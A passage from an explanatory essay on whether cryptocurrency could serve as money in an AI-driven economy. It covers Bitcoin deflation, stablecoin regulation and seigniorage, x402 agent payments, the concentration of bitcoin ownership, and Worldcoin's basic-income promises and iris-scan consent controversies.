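- A saver who leaves coins untouched can buy 10 per cent more with them every year, without lending to anyone or investing in anything.
- A worker whose wage is fixed in coins gets a 10 per cent real pay rise every year. The employer can afford it if each worker also produces 10 per cent more. If output per worker rises by only 2 per cent while the firm's prices fall as fast as the average, the firm takes in about 7 per cent less per worker. It then has to cut wages, which workers resist, or cut jobs.

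The economist George Selgin argued in *Less Than Zero* (1997) that falling prices do no harm when rising productivity causes them. Firms' costs fall along with their prices, so profits hold up and money wages need not fall. Debts grow in real terms, but so do debtors' incomes. New loans can also carry lower interest rates if everyone expects prices to fall. Historical evidence supports this view. In *The costs of deflations* (2015), Claudio Borio and colleagues at the BIS examined 38 economies over about 140 years and found only a weak link between falling consumer prices and slower growth, with the Great Depression as the main exception.

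Selgin's argument holds for debtors whose incomes grow with the economy. In the forecast of a world without work, machines produce the growth and many people lose their wages. A family with a mortgage in cryptocurrency would then owe more in real terms while earning less.

A fixed supply is also dangerous in a panic. If people hold on to their coins and velocity drops by 10 per cent in the same year, prices fall by 18 per cent instead of 9. A central bank could offset the drop by issuing more money, but Bitcoin has no institution that can do this.

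Some crypto advocates use Musk's prediction of huge output as an argument for Bitcoin, because no government can increase its supply. In the Swedish news article *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, Colliander (2026) points out that a fixed supply would cause the falling prices that Musk warns of. A government also could not create bitcoins to pay for the cheques he proposes.

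### Stablecoins and the three tests

Stablecoins avoid most of these problems because their issuers tie them to the dollar. People can send them across borders at any hour, and those in countries with high inflation use them to hold dollars without an American bank account. However, BIS figures show that people use stablecoins mainly to trade other crypto assets. Stablecoin transactions came to an estimated $28 trillion in 2025, less than the largest US wholesale payment systems settle in three working weeks. The stablecoin total also includes transfers between wallets with the same owner.

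In 2025 the BIS asked whether stablecoins could become the mainstay of a monetary system, and judged that they fail three tests.

**Singleness** means that a dollar is worth a dollar whoever issued it. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the banks settle in central bank money, so it doesn't matter to the recipient which bank the payer uses. Someone who accepts a stablecoin gets a claim on its issuer, and the market price of that claim can fall below a dollar. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC fell below 90 cents because its issuer, Circle, had $3.3 billion of its reserves in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed.

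**Elasticity** means the supply of money can expand when the economy needs it. A bank can lend a firm $1 million by crediting the firm's account. A stablecoin issuer creates a token only after someone has paid a dollar for it, so it can't provide credit when many firms need cash at once.

**Integrity** means protection against crime. Banks check who their customers are and can stop suspicious payments. Anyone can hold stablecoins in a private wallet without showing identification, and issuers usually freeze tokens only after something has gone wrong.

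The industry has an answer to each of these objections. After the 2023 scare, Circle argued that the bank was the weak point and that issuers should be able to keep full reserves where bank failures can't affect them. On elasticity, supporters say a payment token doesn't have to create credit, any more than a prepaid card does, because banks can go on lending. On integrity, they point to the public ledger, which lets investigators trace every transfer. The analytics company Chainalysis put known illicit activity at well under 1 per cent of crypto transaction value in 2024, although stablecoins accounted for most of that illicit activity.

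The answer on elasticity is convincing while stablecoins are small, but weaker if they replace bank deposits on a large scale, because banks use deposits to fund loans. The BIS judged whether stablecoins could support the whole monetary system, and they could fail that test and still be useful for sending money abroad.

### How the law treats stablecoins, and how large the market is

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have responded mainly to the risk that an issuer can't pay token holders. The American GENIUS Act, which takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, requires issuers to hold full reserves and publish their redemption policies and fees. It also gives token holders a priority claim on the reserves if an issuer goes bankrupt. The act bars issuers from paying interest to holders, though the BIS notes that other companies, such as exchanges, may be able to offer similar rewards.

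The European Union has regulated stablecoins under its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) since June 2024. Issuers of tokens tied to a single currency must redeem them at face value, normally free of charge, and keep a minimum share of the reserves in banks. Neither issuers nor exchanges may pay interest on these tokens. To protect the euro, MiCA also requires issuers to stop creating a foreign-currency token if people in the euro area use it for a daily average of more than 1 million payments worth more than €200 million in total.

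Even so, the dollar stablecoin USDC makes up more than 95 per cent of the observable value of stablecoins in the EU, and euro stablecoins make up about 1 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Stablecoins Exceed $305 Billion* (2026).

The world's stablecoins were worth $283.6 billion on 27 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026). That is less than 2 per cent of the deposits in American commercial banks. The stablecoin market lost $14.8 billion in November, its worst month since May 2022, and was on course for its first annual decline since 2023, according to CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026).

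### Why dollar stablecoins extend state money

If a shopkeeper in Buenos Aires moves her savings from pesos into USDC, she replaces Argentina's money with a token tied to America's. Her savings now rise and fall with the dollar, so the Federal Reserve's decisions affect her more than those of her own central bank. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) calls the spread of such tokens abroad "stealth dollarisation". The issuer puts her money into assets such as US Treasury bills, which makes it slightly cheaper for the American government to borrow. The BIS cites evidence that a $3.5 billion increase in stablecoins lowers Treasury bill yields by 0.025 to 0.05 percentage points.

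Stablecoins could therefore displace weak state currencies, but they would displace them with a stronger one.

### Would AI agents pay each other in cryptocurrency?

Armstrong's prediction has a sound technical basis. An agent might need a thousand small pieces of data in an hour, each costing a fraction of a cent, and the card fee on each purchase would exceed its price. Coinbase introduced a protocol called x402 for such purchases in May 2025. The agent requests a web page or a piece of data, and the server replies with a price. The agent then signs a stablecoin payment, and an intermediary called a facilitator records it on a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

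*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain developed at Coinbase, by the third quarter of 2026. But more than 87 per cent of them were for less than 10 cents. The median wait between an agent wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

The number of payments is a poor measure of demand, though, because facilitators cover the fees and anyone can pay themselves millions of times at almost no cost. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. Together the payments were worth only $44.1 million, about 32 cents each. The researchers followed where the money came from and where it ended up:

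- 21 per cent of the payments were fictitious. A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated within a closed group of wallets.
- 64 per cent took place inside a group of linked wallets. These could be a company's internal bookkeeping, but they don't show that independent customers are buying anything.
- 15 per cent went to recipients with no detectable link to the payer.

By value, at most $20.3 million could have been independent trade, and only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name.

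A script that runs on a timer leaves the same trace as an AI agent, so even real purchases may not come from agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) removed suspicious payments from $52.7 million of x402 transactions on three blockchains, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025, looked like the work of agents. Hodge estimates that agents currently spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The method may miss agents that buy the same service repeatedly at a fixed price, but even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, the market would be very small.

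The totals also depend on what analysts count. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) used a wider definition and counted far more money moving in August, but almost all of it passed through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains.

Agent payments could grow quickly from this base, and Visa, Mastercard and Google have joined the foundation that oversees x402. But 99.6 per cent of the value in Hodge's data was in USDC, so this growth would not displace the dollar. Agents may not need a blockchain for larger purchases, because OpenAI and Stripe have a rival standard that lets an AI assistant buy from ordinary merchants during a conversation.

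### Would abundance make money irrelevant?

The choice of currency wouldn't matter if Musk's longer-term prediction came true. He told Kamath that "in a future where anyone can have anything", people would no longer need money "as a database for labor allocation", according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Elon Musk Calls Bitcoin a 'Fundamental' And 'Physics-Based Currency'*. If machines did all the work, there would be no human labour to allocate, but money also allocates other scarce things, and robots can't make all of them plentiful.

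Land is the clearest example of something that would stay scarce however productive robots became. If 50,000 families want one of 1,000 houses on a particular beach, 49,000 of them will miss out. A society can allocate the houses by price, lottery, queue or official decision. If it holds a lottery and lets the winners swap their houses for other things, people will want a common unit for comparing offers, and that unit would be a form of money.

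Energy and computing capacity could become far cheaper and still be scarce, because people would find more uses for them. An hour on a data centre's chips can go to designing drugs or making films, but not both. Altman's idea of giving everyone a share of computing capacity that they could sell makes sense only if other people would pay for it. Musk calls energy "the true currency", which also implies that it would still have a price. But energy would be an awkward currency, because electricity is expensive to store and its price varies by place and hour.

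Some goods are scarce by definition. Only one person can own an original painting, and only a few hundred can sit near the stage at a concert. If everyone became ten times richer, people would bid more for the same seats.

A weaker version of Musk's claim is plausible. If food, clothing and transport became almost free, people might stop thinking about what they cost, as many already have with tap water, and money would matter in fewer parts of life. Musk's model for a world without money is the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, where machines supply nearly everything. But in *Look to Windward* (2000), there are too few seats for a live concert, and citizens trade so many favours for them that one character says they have practically reinvented money.

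## Who would gain if money moved to cryptocurrency?

Bitcoin and stablecoins would enrich different people. If more demand for bitcoin raises its price, the people who already own it gain. A dollar stablecoin stays at one dollar however many people use it, so its holders gain nothing from wider use. The company that issues it earns interest on its reserves, which grow as people buy more of the coin, so the company's owners gain.

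### Why an address is not a person

Anyone can look up how many coins each address holds on Bitcoin's public ledger. An address works like an account number, except that anyone can create as many as they like without giving a name. Ownership can look more concentrated than it is when an exchange keeps the coins of a million customers at a handful of addresses, or less concentrated when a rich investor spreads coins over hundreds. Companies and funds also hold coins for their investors. Strategy, an American company that raises money to buy bitcoin, had more than 670,000 coins at the end of 2025, over 3 per cent of the total, which its many shareholders own indirectly.

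Makarov and Schoar (2022, first released in 2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, tried to correct for these problems using data up to the end of 2020. When one payment drew coins from several addresses, they assigned those addresses to a single owner, because the payer must have the keys to all of them. They then traced the source of the coins in the 2,258 addresses that held at least 1,000 bitcoins each. If the coins came from an active exchange or a similar business, they classed the address as an intermediary's. They linked 1,154 addresses to intermediaries, while 1,013 seemed to belong to individual investors. They also counted holdings of 1 to 1,000 bitcoins as belonging to individuals if the coins had not moved during 2020, because a business would probably have used them.

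By this count, intermediaries held 5.5 million bitcoins and individuals held 8.5 million. The 10,000 largest individual holders had 4.8 million, or 26 per cent of the 18.5 million then in circulation. (Makarov and Schoar also round the 4.8 million to 5 million, which gives 27 per cent.) TIME's *Bitcoin Is Still Concentrated in a Few Hands, Study Finds* (2021) put the share of the top 10,000 higher, at about one-third. TIME probably confused this with the share held by intermediaries, which is "roughly one-third" in the 2022 version of the paper.

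The 26 per cent figure could be too high, because some owners have lost their keys and can never spend their coins. About 1.6 million of the coins in the top 10,000 holdings had not moved since 2017. If all of those were lost, the group's other coins would make up 19 per cent of what remained. The figure could also be too low. Nobody knows who Nakamoto is, so Makarov and Schoar treated the million or more coins that Nakamoto mined in Bitcoin's early days as the property of 20,000 different people. If one person owns them all, the top 10,000 held about 31 per cent.

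American household wealth is less concentrated than Bitcoin. At the end of 2020 the richest 1 per cent of households owned more than 35 per cent of it, and the richest 0.1 per cent owned about 16 per cent. If Bitcoin had 71 million holders, as the exchange Crypto.com estimated, the top 10,000 made up 0.014 per cent of them and owned 26 per cent of the coins.

The comparison is rough because bitcoin is one asset, while wealth includes everything people own. Ownership of a single asset is often more concentrated than wealth overall. For example, a founder can own a fifth of a company but a negligible share of the country's wealth. But the comparison also leaves out the large majority of people, who own no bitcoin, and counting them would make bitcoin ownership look even more unequal.

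### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Hussain, Ahmad and Rehmani (2026), in *Crypto-Microeconomics*, used the ledger from July 2025 and looked only at owners whose type they could identify, for example because an address appeared in a public record of a fraud or next to a username on a forum such as BitcoinTalk. Exchanges, payment companies and other services held 75 per cent of the coins in the sample. Owners linked to thefts, Ponzi schemes and similar abuse held 24 per cent. Among the 3,907 individuals who had any coins, the Gini coefficient was 0.9993, close to the maximum of 1.

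This sample is a poor guide to bitcoin owners in general. It contains 944,756 bitcoins, less than 5 per cent of all coins in existence, and people who post their addresses on forums are unusual. One of the 3,907 individuals had 4,929 of the group's 5,409 bitcoins, or 91 per cent, which pushes the Gini coefficient above 0.9 whatever the other 3,906 own. One owner also accounts for more than a third of the coins linked to abuse.

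The result also depends on whether researchers count addresses or owners. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which the Gini coefficient for bitcoin addresses fell from 0.997 in 2013 to 0.653 in 2023. In another study they cite, the coefficient rose from 0.65 to 0.73 when the researchers grouped addresses by owner. Coins have probably spread to more people since 2013, but some of the fall may be due to owners using more addresses. For the largest individual holders, Makarov and Schoar's figures for 2020 are still the better guide.

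### What a higher price does to shares of wealth

Suppose an economy has houses, factories and other real assets worth 5,000, and coins worth 50. One woman owns half the coins and nothing else. The price of coins rises to 20 times its old level, she trades half her coins for real assets, and then the coins become worthless. The table shows her share of all wealth at each stage.

| Stage | Her wealth | All wealth | Her share |
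|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25 | 5,050 | 0.5% |
| The coins rise to 1,000 | 500 | 6,000 | 8.3% |
| She swaps coins worth 250 for real assets | 500 | 6,000 | 8.3% |
| The coins become worthless | 250 | 5,000 | 5.0% |

When the coins rise in price, the economy has no more houses or factories than before, but a holder can claim a larger part of what exists. Nobody else has lost anything yet. Suppose she then swaps her coins for 5 per cent of the economy's real assets, ten times her original share of wealth. If the coins later become worthless, she keeps those assets, and the people who sold them to her bear the loss.

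The top 10,000 bitcoin holders had 4.8 million coins in 2020. If they had kept them all, the coins would be worth $197 billion at bitcoin's December 2026 low of about $41,000, an average of nearly $20 million per holder. At the $1 million price that the fund manager Cathie Wood has forecast, they would be worth $4.8 trillion, or $480 million per holder, although the holders could not all sell without driving the price down.

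Late buyers have often done badly. In a 2022 working paper, Raphael Auer and colleagues at the BIS used downloads of crypto exchange apps in 95 countries to estimate that about three-quarters of users had probably lost money on bitcoin. The result depends on the date, because bitcoin's price was then around $20,000. Users who held on and sold near the October 2025 record made a large profit, and those who bought from them have since lost about two-thirds of their money.

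### The argument that latecomers pay

Most criticism of Bitcoin concerns what happens if the price collapses. Bindseil and Schaaf (2025), in *The distributional consequences of Bitcoin*, ask who pays if it never does. Both work at the European Central Bank, which issues a competing currency, though they write in their own names. Their argument has four steps:

1. Bitcoin's price keeps rising and doesn't crash. They assume this for the sake of argument and don't predict it.
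2. Bitcoin adds nothing to the quantity of goods and services that the economy can produce.
3. People who bought early become richer and consume more, and they pay for it by selling some of their coins each year.
4. Since output is the same as before, other people must consume less, or society must invest less.

A rising share price can also lead people to spend more before a company has produced anything, but if the company succeeds, its output later matches the extra spending. On these assumptions, a rising Bitcoin price leads to extra spending that no later output matches.

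Their model divides people into early holders and latecomers. Each group earns 2 units a year from work and owns 50 units of real assets, which return 2 per cent. The early holders also have coins worth 10 units. Coin prices rise 10 per cent a year, and each year early holders sell coins worth 2 per cent of the gap between the two groups' holdings. Latecomers pay for half of these coins by consuming less and half by handing over real assets.

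Total consumption is 6 units every year. In the first year, early holders consume 3.1 units and latecomers 2.9. After 35 years, the equations give about 3.9 and 2.1, and the early holders own 61 of the 100 units of real assets. The latecomers have valuable coins by then, but as a group they can turn them into goods only by selling them to someone outside the group.

Some evidence supports the third step. Bindseil and Schaaf cite research by Darren Aiello and colleagues, who found that American households spend a larger share of their crypto gains than of their stock gains. Some use the money to buy homes, and house prices rose more in counties where crypto wealth grew faster. First-time buyers who have never owned cryptocurrency may therefore pay more for a house.

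The argument is weaker for people who never buy bitcoin. If latecomers pay for all their coins by consuming less, non-holders lose nothing, as Bindseil and Schaaf acknowledge. If latecomers sell other assets instead, total spending rises and the outcome depends on the central bank. Inflation would hurt non-holders with fixed-rate bonds. If the central bank raised interest rates to prevent inflation, non-holders might consume less for a time but save more, and so recover part of their loss later.

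People who own no cryptocurrency would pay if their government bought coins with tax money. During his 2024 presidential campaign, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised that the US Treasury would buy 550 bitcoins a day until it held at least 4 million. The government already had about 200,000. Buying the other 3.8 million at $41,000 each would cost about $156 billion, or $580 for each of roughly 267 million American adults, and the purchases would probably push the price much higher. Almost all the money would go to existing holders. The bitcoin reserve that President Trump set up in March 2025 started with coins the government had seized, so it did not require this transfer from taxpayers to holders.

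### Better money, inflation and gold

Omid Malekan, who teaches at Columbia Business School, argued in a 2024 response to an earlier version of the paper that Bitcoin benefits society and increases what society can produce. If he is right, the second step of the argument is wrong, and early holders' gains need not come entirely from other people.

Malekan's reply can justify some of the gains, but hardly gains on the scale that Bitcoin's supporters forecast. At $1 million a coin, all bitcoins together would be worth about $20 trillion. To justify that value at a discount rate of 5 per cent, they would have to provide benefits worth $1 trillion a year. Migrants pay roughly $45 billion a year in fees to send money to poorer countries, so even if Bitcoin abolished all those fees, it would provide less than 5 per cent of the required benefit. El Salvador's experience also suggests that few people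 choose bitcoin for payments when they have a stable alternative.

Supporters also say that Bitcoin protects savings from inflation. This is a real benefit for someone whose currency loses half its value in a year and who can't easily get dollars, but the protection is unreliable. Between November 2021 and November 2022, the price of bitcoin fell from about $69,000 to $16,000, while American inflation reached its highest rate in 40 years. Bindseil and Schaaf's argument concerns gains beyond inflation, because a coin that only kept pace with prices wouldn't let its owner buy any more than before.

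Another reply is that the same criticism would apply to gold and land. Bindseil and Schaaf answer that gold, unlike Bitcoin, has uses in electronics, medicine and jewellery, but they accept that its use as a store of value may have raised its price considerably. When that use pushes the price up, owners of gold gain at other people's expense in the same way as owners of Bitcoin.

Land produces something useful every year, because people live and grow food on it. But if the price of building land doubles and nobody builds more homes, landowners can consume more and buyers have to consume less. Rising land prices may well do more harm than a rising bitcoin price, since people can avoid buying bitcoin but have to live somewhere. The comparison with gold and land is therefore correct, and Bitcoin is not uniquely unfair, but latecomers to it may still lose.

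Early buyers took a risk, and most people think investors deserve a reward for that. An investor who risks money on a new factory can be rewarded from what the factory produces. But someone who risked $1,000 on bitcoin in 2012 mostly paid a previous owner, so whether the risk produced anything for others depends on how useful Bitcoin is.

### Who earns the interest on stablecoins?

The profit from issuing money is called seigniorage. If a stablecoin issuer puts a customer's $100 into Treasury bills that yield 3.5 per cent, it earns $3.50 a year for as long as someone holds the tokens.

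Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, reported a net profit of more than $10 billion for 2025, after making more than $13 billion in 2024, according to The Block's *Tether rakes in over $10 billion net profit in 2025*. Tether is a private company, so these profits belong to its owners, not to the people who use its tokens.

Tether made an operating profit of $4.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (*Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元*, 2026). Most of it came from Treasury bills and short-term loans against securities. Tether held about $19 billion of gold and $8 billion of bitcoin at the end of September, so its wealth depends on their prices and on interest rates.

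Circle, the issuer of USDC, earned $658 million on its reserves in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Circle Reports 8% Rise in Average USDC Circulation to $73.3 Billion* (2026). That was 7.5 per cent less than a year earlier, because interest rates had fallen. In 2024, Circle paid Coinbase about $908 million, more than half of its reserve income that year, for distributing USDC.

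For the whole stablecoin market, worth $283.6 billion in late November 2026, the sum is:

$283.6 billion × 3.5% = $9.9 billion a year

Divided among American adults, this comes to about $37 each. At a market value of $300 billion and an interest rate of 4 per cent, the income would be $12 billion, or $45 each. These totals are enormous for a few companies, but dividing them among all adults would make almost no difference to household incomes.

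The sum would be larger if stablecoins replaced cash. Dollar notes in circulation are worth roughly $2.4 trillion, which at 3.5 per cent would earn $84 billion a year, or about $315 per American adult. The Federal Reserve now earns the return on the assets behind those notes and passes any profit to the Treasury. Replacing notes with private stablecoins would move that income from the public to the issuers' shareholders. If people instead moved money out of bank accounts that pay no interest, the issuers would gain mainly at the expense of banks' shareholders.

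Bitcoin also generates seigniorage, but miners spend most of it on the electricity and machines they need to compete for new coins. The network creates about 450 coins a day, worth about $18 million at $41,000 each, for the miners who supply its computing power. Mining is also concentrated. Makarov and Schoar estimated that the largest 55 to 60 miners controlled at least half the computing power at the end of 2020.

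### Can stablecoin holders receive the interest?

Someone who keeps $1,000 in a stablecoin for a year gives up about $35 that Treasury bills would have paid. A saver in a country with high inflation may accept that loss in order to hold dollars. An American with access to a money market fund, which passes on most of the interest it earns, gets less in return for giving up that income.

In October 2026 regulators decided how the GENIUS Act's ban on interest applies to exchanges and other companies that don't issue stablecoins (Roll Call, *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight*, 2026). Under the final rule, an exchange can't pay customers just for holding or using stablecoins. It may be able to reward other activities, which the regulator will judge case by case. One likely example is depositing stablecoins in a liquidity pool, where other people trade against them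 and the depositor receives part of the trading fees.

An earlier draft would have presumed such arrangements illegal unless the companies could show otherwise. The crypto industry welcomed the change and the American Bankers Association opposed it. A broader crypto bill, the Clarity Act, would let regulators stop the rewards if small banks lost too many deposits, but it has stalled in the Senate.

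Banks support the ban on interest because they fear that customers would otherwise move their deposits into stablecoins. The ban also helps stablecoin issuers. If they could pay interest, competition would probably force them to pass most of their interest income on to holders, and a company like Tether would earn far less.

### Who profits from new tokens?

People who create a new token can gain more than those who issue a stablecoin, because they don't have to back it with anything. Circle sold $182 million of a new token, ARC, before its launch and counted the money as revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The sale made up 21 per cent of that quarter's revenue, which would otherwise have fallen from a year earlier, according to 蕃新聞's *Circle第三季營收8.65億美元年增17% ARC代幣預售撐腰、裁員約5%* (2026). The buyers' profit or loss will depend on what other people later pay for the tokens.

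Early buyers have sometimes made large gains. In *Digital Tulips?*, Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky studied the boom in token sales of 2017 and early 2018. They found an average return of 179 per cent between the sale and the first day of trading, which came 16 days later on average. Many tokens never reached an exchange, but the average return was still 82 per cent when they counted every token not listed within 60 days as a total loss. These averages come from a boom, when new buyers kept arriving and paying more.

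The token that President Trump launched in January 2025 shows what can happen to those later buyers. It is a memecoin, a token with no purpose beyond trading and entertainment, and companies linked to Trump kept 80 per cent of the planned supply. By May 2025, according to Chainalysis, about 764,000 wallets had lost money on it. Another 58 had made more than $10 million each, about $1.1 billion in total, and the creators had collected about $320 million in trading fees. One person can have several wallets, so the number of people who lost money is probably lower.

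## Can a cryptocurrency pay for a basic income?

World, which launched as Worldcoin in July 2023, also created a new token, but it set most of the supply aside for the public. In *Introducing Worldcoin*, Blania and Altman (2023) presented the project as a possible path to an AI-funded UBI, but did not explain which AI companies would fund it or why those companies would agree. Alex Blania runs Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World's hardware and software.

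### How World tries to pay each person only once

Anyone can open a thousand cryptocurrency wallets, so a scheme that paid every wallet would pay some people a thousand times. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of ways to prevent this, covers "proof of personhood": evidence that an account belongs to a real human who has no other account. World's version works like this:

1. A person downloads an app and visits an Orb, a device the size of a football that photographs their irises.
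2. Software turns the image into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone who has already signed up. If there is no match, the person receives a World ID, which stays on their phone.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that confirms the ID is valid without revealing whose it is.
4. Where the law allows, the user can claim grants of the token, WLD, and keep them or sell them on an exchange. Binance, OKX and Bitget listed WLD soon after its release, Fortune (2023) reported.

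Other projects avoid the iris scan. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* describes BrightID, whose members vouch for each other, and Proof of Humanity, which combines vouching with a video of the person's face.

None of this stops a person from signing up honestly and then selling the identity. *SoK* (2023), a survey of online identity systems, raises this problem about proof of personhood in general. World's app can now compare the user's face with the record from the Orb, which makes a sold identity harder to use. But someone who needs $10 today can still promise a buyer all their future grants. Altman's 2021 plan for the United States would have banned such deals, and a government could enforce that ban much more easily than World could.

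### Who gets the tokens, and when?

World's white paper limits the supply to 10 billion tokens for 15 years, after which the network's governance can add up to 1.5 per cent a year. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023) gives the shares below. The last column shows their value at $0.34 a token, the price in early November 2026.

| Recipient | Share | Tokens | Value |
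|---|---|---|---|
| The community, including users | 75% | 7.5 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Investors in Tools for Humanity | 13.5% | 1.35 billion | $459 million |
| The initial development team | 9.8% | 980 million | $333 million |
| Reserve | 1.7% | 170 million | $58 million |

Insiders' share is 25 per cent, up from 20 per cent in an earlier plan. Companies linked to Trump kept a much larger share of his memecoin, 80 per cent, but few people share the insiders' 25 per cent. Tools for Humanity had just over 500 staff in mid-2026. If 500 people held the team's tokens in equal parts, each would have about $670,000. The community's tokens, divided equally among the world's 8 billion people, would come to 32 cents per person.

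At launch, no more than 143 million tokens could circulate: 43 million for users who had already verified and 100 million on loan to trading firms outside the United States. The price of the whole supply was therefore based on trading in less than 1.5 per cent of it. DL News reported that critics warned at the time that much larger releases of tokens later would destroy the price.

By July 2026 about 3.5 billion of World's tokens were in circulation. That month World cut the number it releases each day from 5.1 million to 2.9 million and reduced the community's part the most, according to Bashir (2026). The new rate still adds more than a billion tokens a year, or 30 per cent of the July total.

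### What users have received

By July 2026, more than 39 million people had joined World and an Orb had verified more than 18 million of them, according to the World Foundation (2026), the non-profit that oversees the network. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) reports that the original goal was a billion. The number verified is less than 2 per cent of that goal.

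Blockworks' *World’s killer consumer app might be UBI*, written when WLD traded near $1, estimated that the average user had received about 50 tokens. Their value depended almost entirely on when the user sold them. The price peaked at about $11.70 in March 2024. The October price below is from EconoTimes' *Worldcoin (WLD) Slides 13.44% to $0.4669 in Latest Snapshot* (2026), and the November price is from its *Worldcoin (WLD) Down 10.94% Over 24 Hours in Latest Market Data* (2026).

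| Date | Price of one WLD | Value of 50 WLD |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 (peak) | $11.70 | $585 |
| May 2025 | $1.15 | $58 |
| March 2026 | $0.27 | $14 |
| 20 October 2026 | $0.59 | $29 |
| 5 November 2026 | $0.34 | $17 |

Blockworks estimates that World's grants were worth $1.61 billion in total, valued at the time World handed them out. Users who sold straight away received roughly that value for their grants, but anyone who bought from them at the peak and held on had lost 97 per cent by November 2026.

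Now suppose World gave its entire supply to the world's population in equal parts:

10 billion × $0.34 ÷ 8 billion people = 42 cents each

If all 10 billion tokens were divided equally among the world's roughly 8 billion people, each share would be worth 31 cents at a token price of 25 cents, and would have been worth less than $15 at the 2024 peak. Each person would receive this once, not every month. Even these estimates are too high, because a quarter of the tokens belong to insiders or the reserve, and selling all 10 billion would drive the price down.

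Paying only the 18 million verified users $1,000 a month, the amount in Altman's cash study, would cost $18 billion a month. All the WLD in circulation was worth roughly $1.2 billion in November, enough to cover about two days of payments.

### Who pays when recipients sell?

The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* (2026) explains that WLD is not a share in Tools for Humanity and gives its holders no right to profits. As with bitcoin, sellers as a group can receive only what buyers pay, minus fees.

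New tokens make this harder. If buyers are willing to hold $1.2 billion of WLD in total and 3.5 billion tokens exist, each is worth 34 cents. After another year of releases at the current rate, there would be nearly 4.6 billion tokens, and the same $1.2 billion would put the price at 26 cents. An analyst quoted in The Defiant's *Ongoing Unlocks Pressure WLD Despite Record Activity on World Chain* described the network as "fighting high levels of inflation" for this reason. If recipients sold all their new tokens, buyers would have to put in another $360 million every year to keep the price at 34 cents. If all of that money went to verified users, each would get $20 a year.

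Users aren't the only sellers. The foundation has sold tokens as well:

- In May 2025 it sold 117 million for $135 million to early investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, according to FXStreet's *WLD rallies as Worldcoin Foundation raises $135 million for network expansion* (2025).
- In March 2026 it sold about 239 million for $65 million, partly to pay for making more Orbs, according to Biometric Update's *World raises $65M in token liquidation to fund more biometric Orbs*.
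- In July 2026 it raised $52.5 million from buyers who can't resell for a year.

The money from these token sales pays for the network that signs people up, so users benefit indirectly. But the sales also leave some buyers with large holdings. Eightco, a listed company that took part in the July round, held 302 million WLD that month, according to AAP (2026). That was more than 8 per cent of the tokens in circulation, and equal to the grants that six million average users had received.

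A defender of World could reply that state money has no revenue behind it either, yet governments profit from issuing it. They do, because people keep some on hand to pay taxes, wages and bills. If WLD became useful in that way, new tokens could fund some payments, but these would be small even if World succeeded far beyond expectations. If people wanted to hold $2.4 trillion of WLD, as much as all the dollar notes in circulation, World could give each of 8 billion people a one-time payment of $300. If demand then grew by 5 per cent a year, World could give everyone $15 a year in new tokens without lowering the price.

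### What would put income behind a token?

World plans to collect revenue from fees that applications pay for proof that a user is human. Users generated more than 475 million of these proofs in the network's first three years. At an assumed fee of 10 cents each, they would have brought in $47.5 million, or $2.64 per verified user over the whole period. The foundation wants the fees to support the network's operation and growth, and has not promised them to users.

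A legal claim on company profits would be worth more. If an AI company that makes $10 billion a year in profit signed over 5 per cent of it to token holders, they would receive $500 million a year. That is $28 for each of World's verified users, or 6 cents for everyone alive. A larger share of larger profits would pay more, but such a token is in effect a company share, and giving one to everybody would be universal basic capital. Taxes could also fund the payment, but then the government could just as well pay it in dollars.

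World now says little about basic income. The foundation's July 2026 announcement of its new funding doesn't mention it, and presents World ID as a way for businesses to tell people from machines. Zoom, Docusign and Tinder have adopted World ID, as did the fund managers Bain Capital and VanEck in October, according to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). On Zoom, a blue badge shows that the person on the call is human and is who they claim to be. World changed its emphasis while Altman was losing faith in cash payments.

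Proof of personhood could still help distribute a basic income that someone else funds, especially in countries where many people have no official identity document. Most rich countries can already identify recipients from tax and social security records.

### Consent to the iris scan

World recruited its first users mainly in poorer countries. Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi interviewed more than 35 people in six countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Sudan, for an investigation published in MIT Technology Review in April 2022. They found that the project's representatives used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than the company acknowledged, and failed to obtain meaningful informed consent. Local contractors earned money for each person they signed up, which gave them a reason to hurry. Blania replied that the reporters had looked at the testing operation of a young start-up.

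Regulators later raised similar objections. Kenya's government suspended sign-ups in August 2023, when the free tokens were worth about $50. In 2025 the country's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there. Spain's data protection agency stopped the scans in March 2024 after complaints, some of them about the scanning of minors. Hong Kong's regulator did the same two months later because it considered the collection of face and iris images unnecessary. South Korea fined the project about $830,000. Indonesia and the Philippines have also investigated or restricted it, according to The Block.

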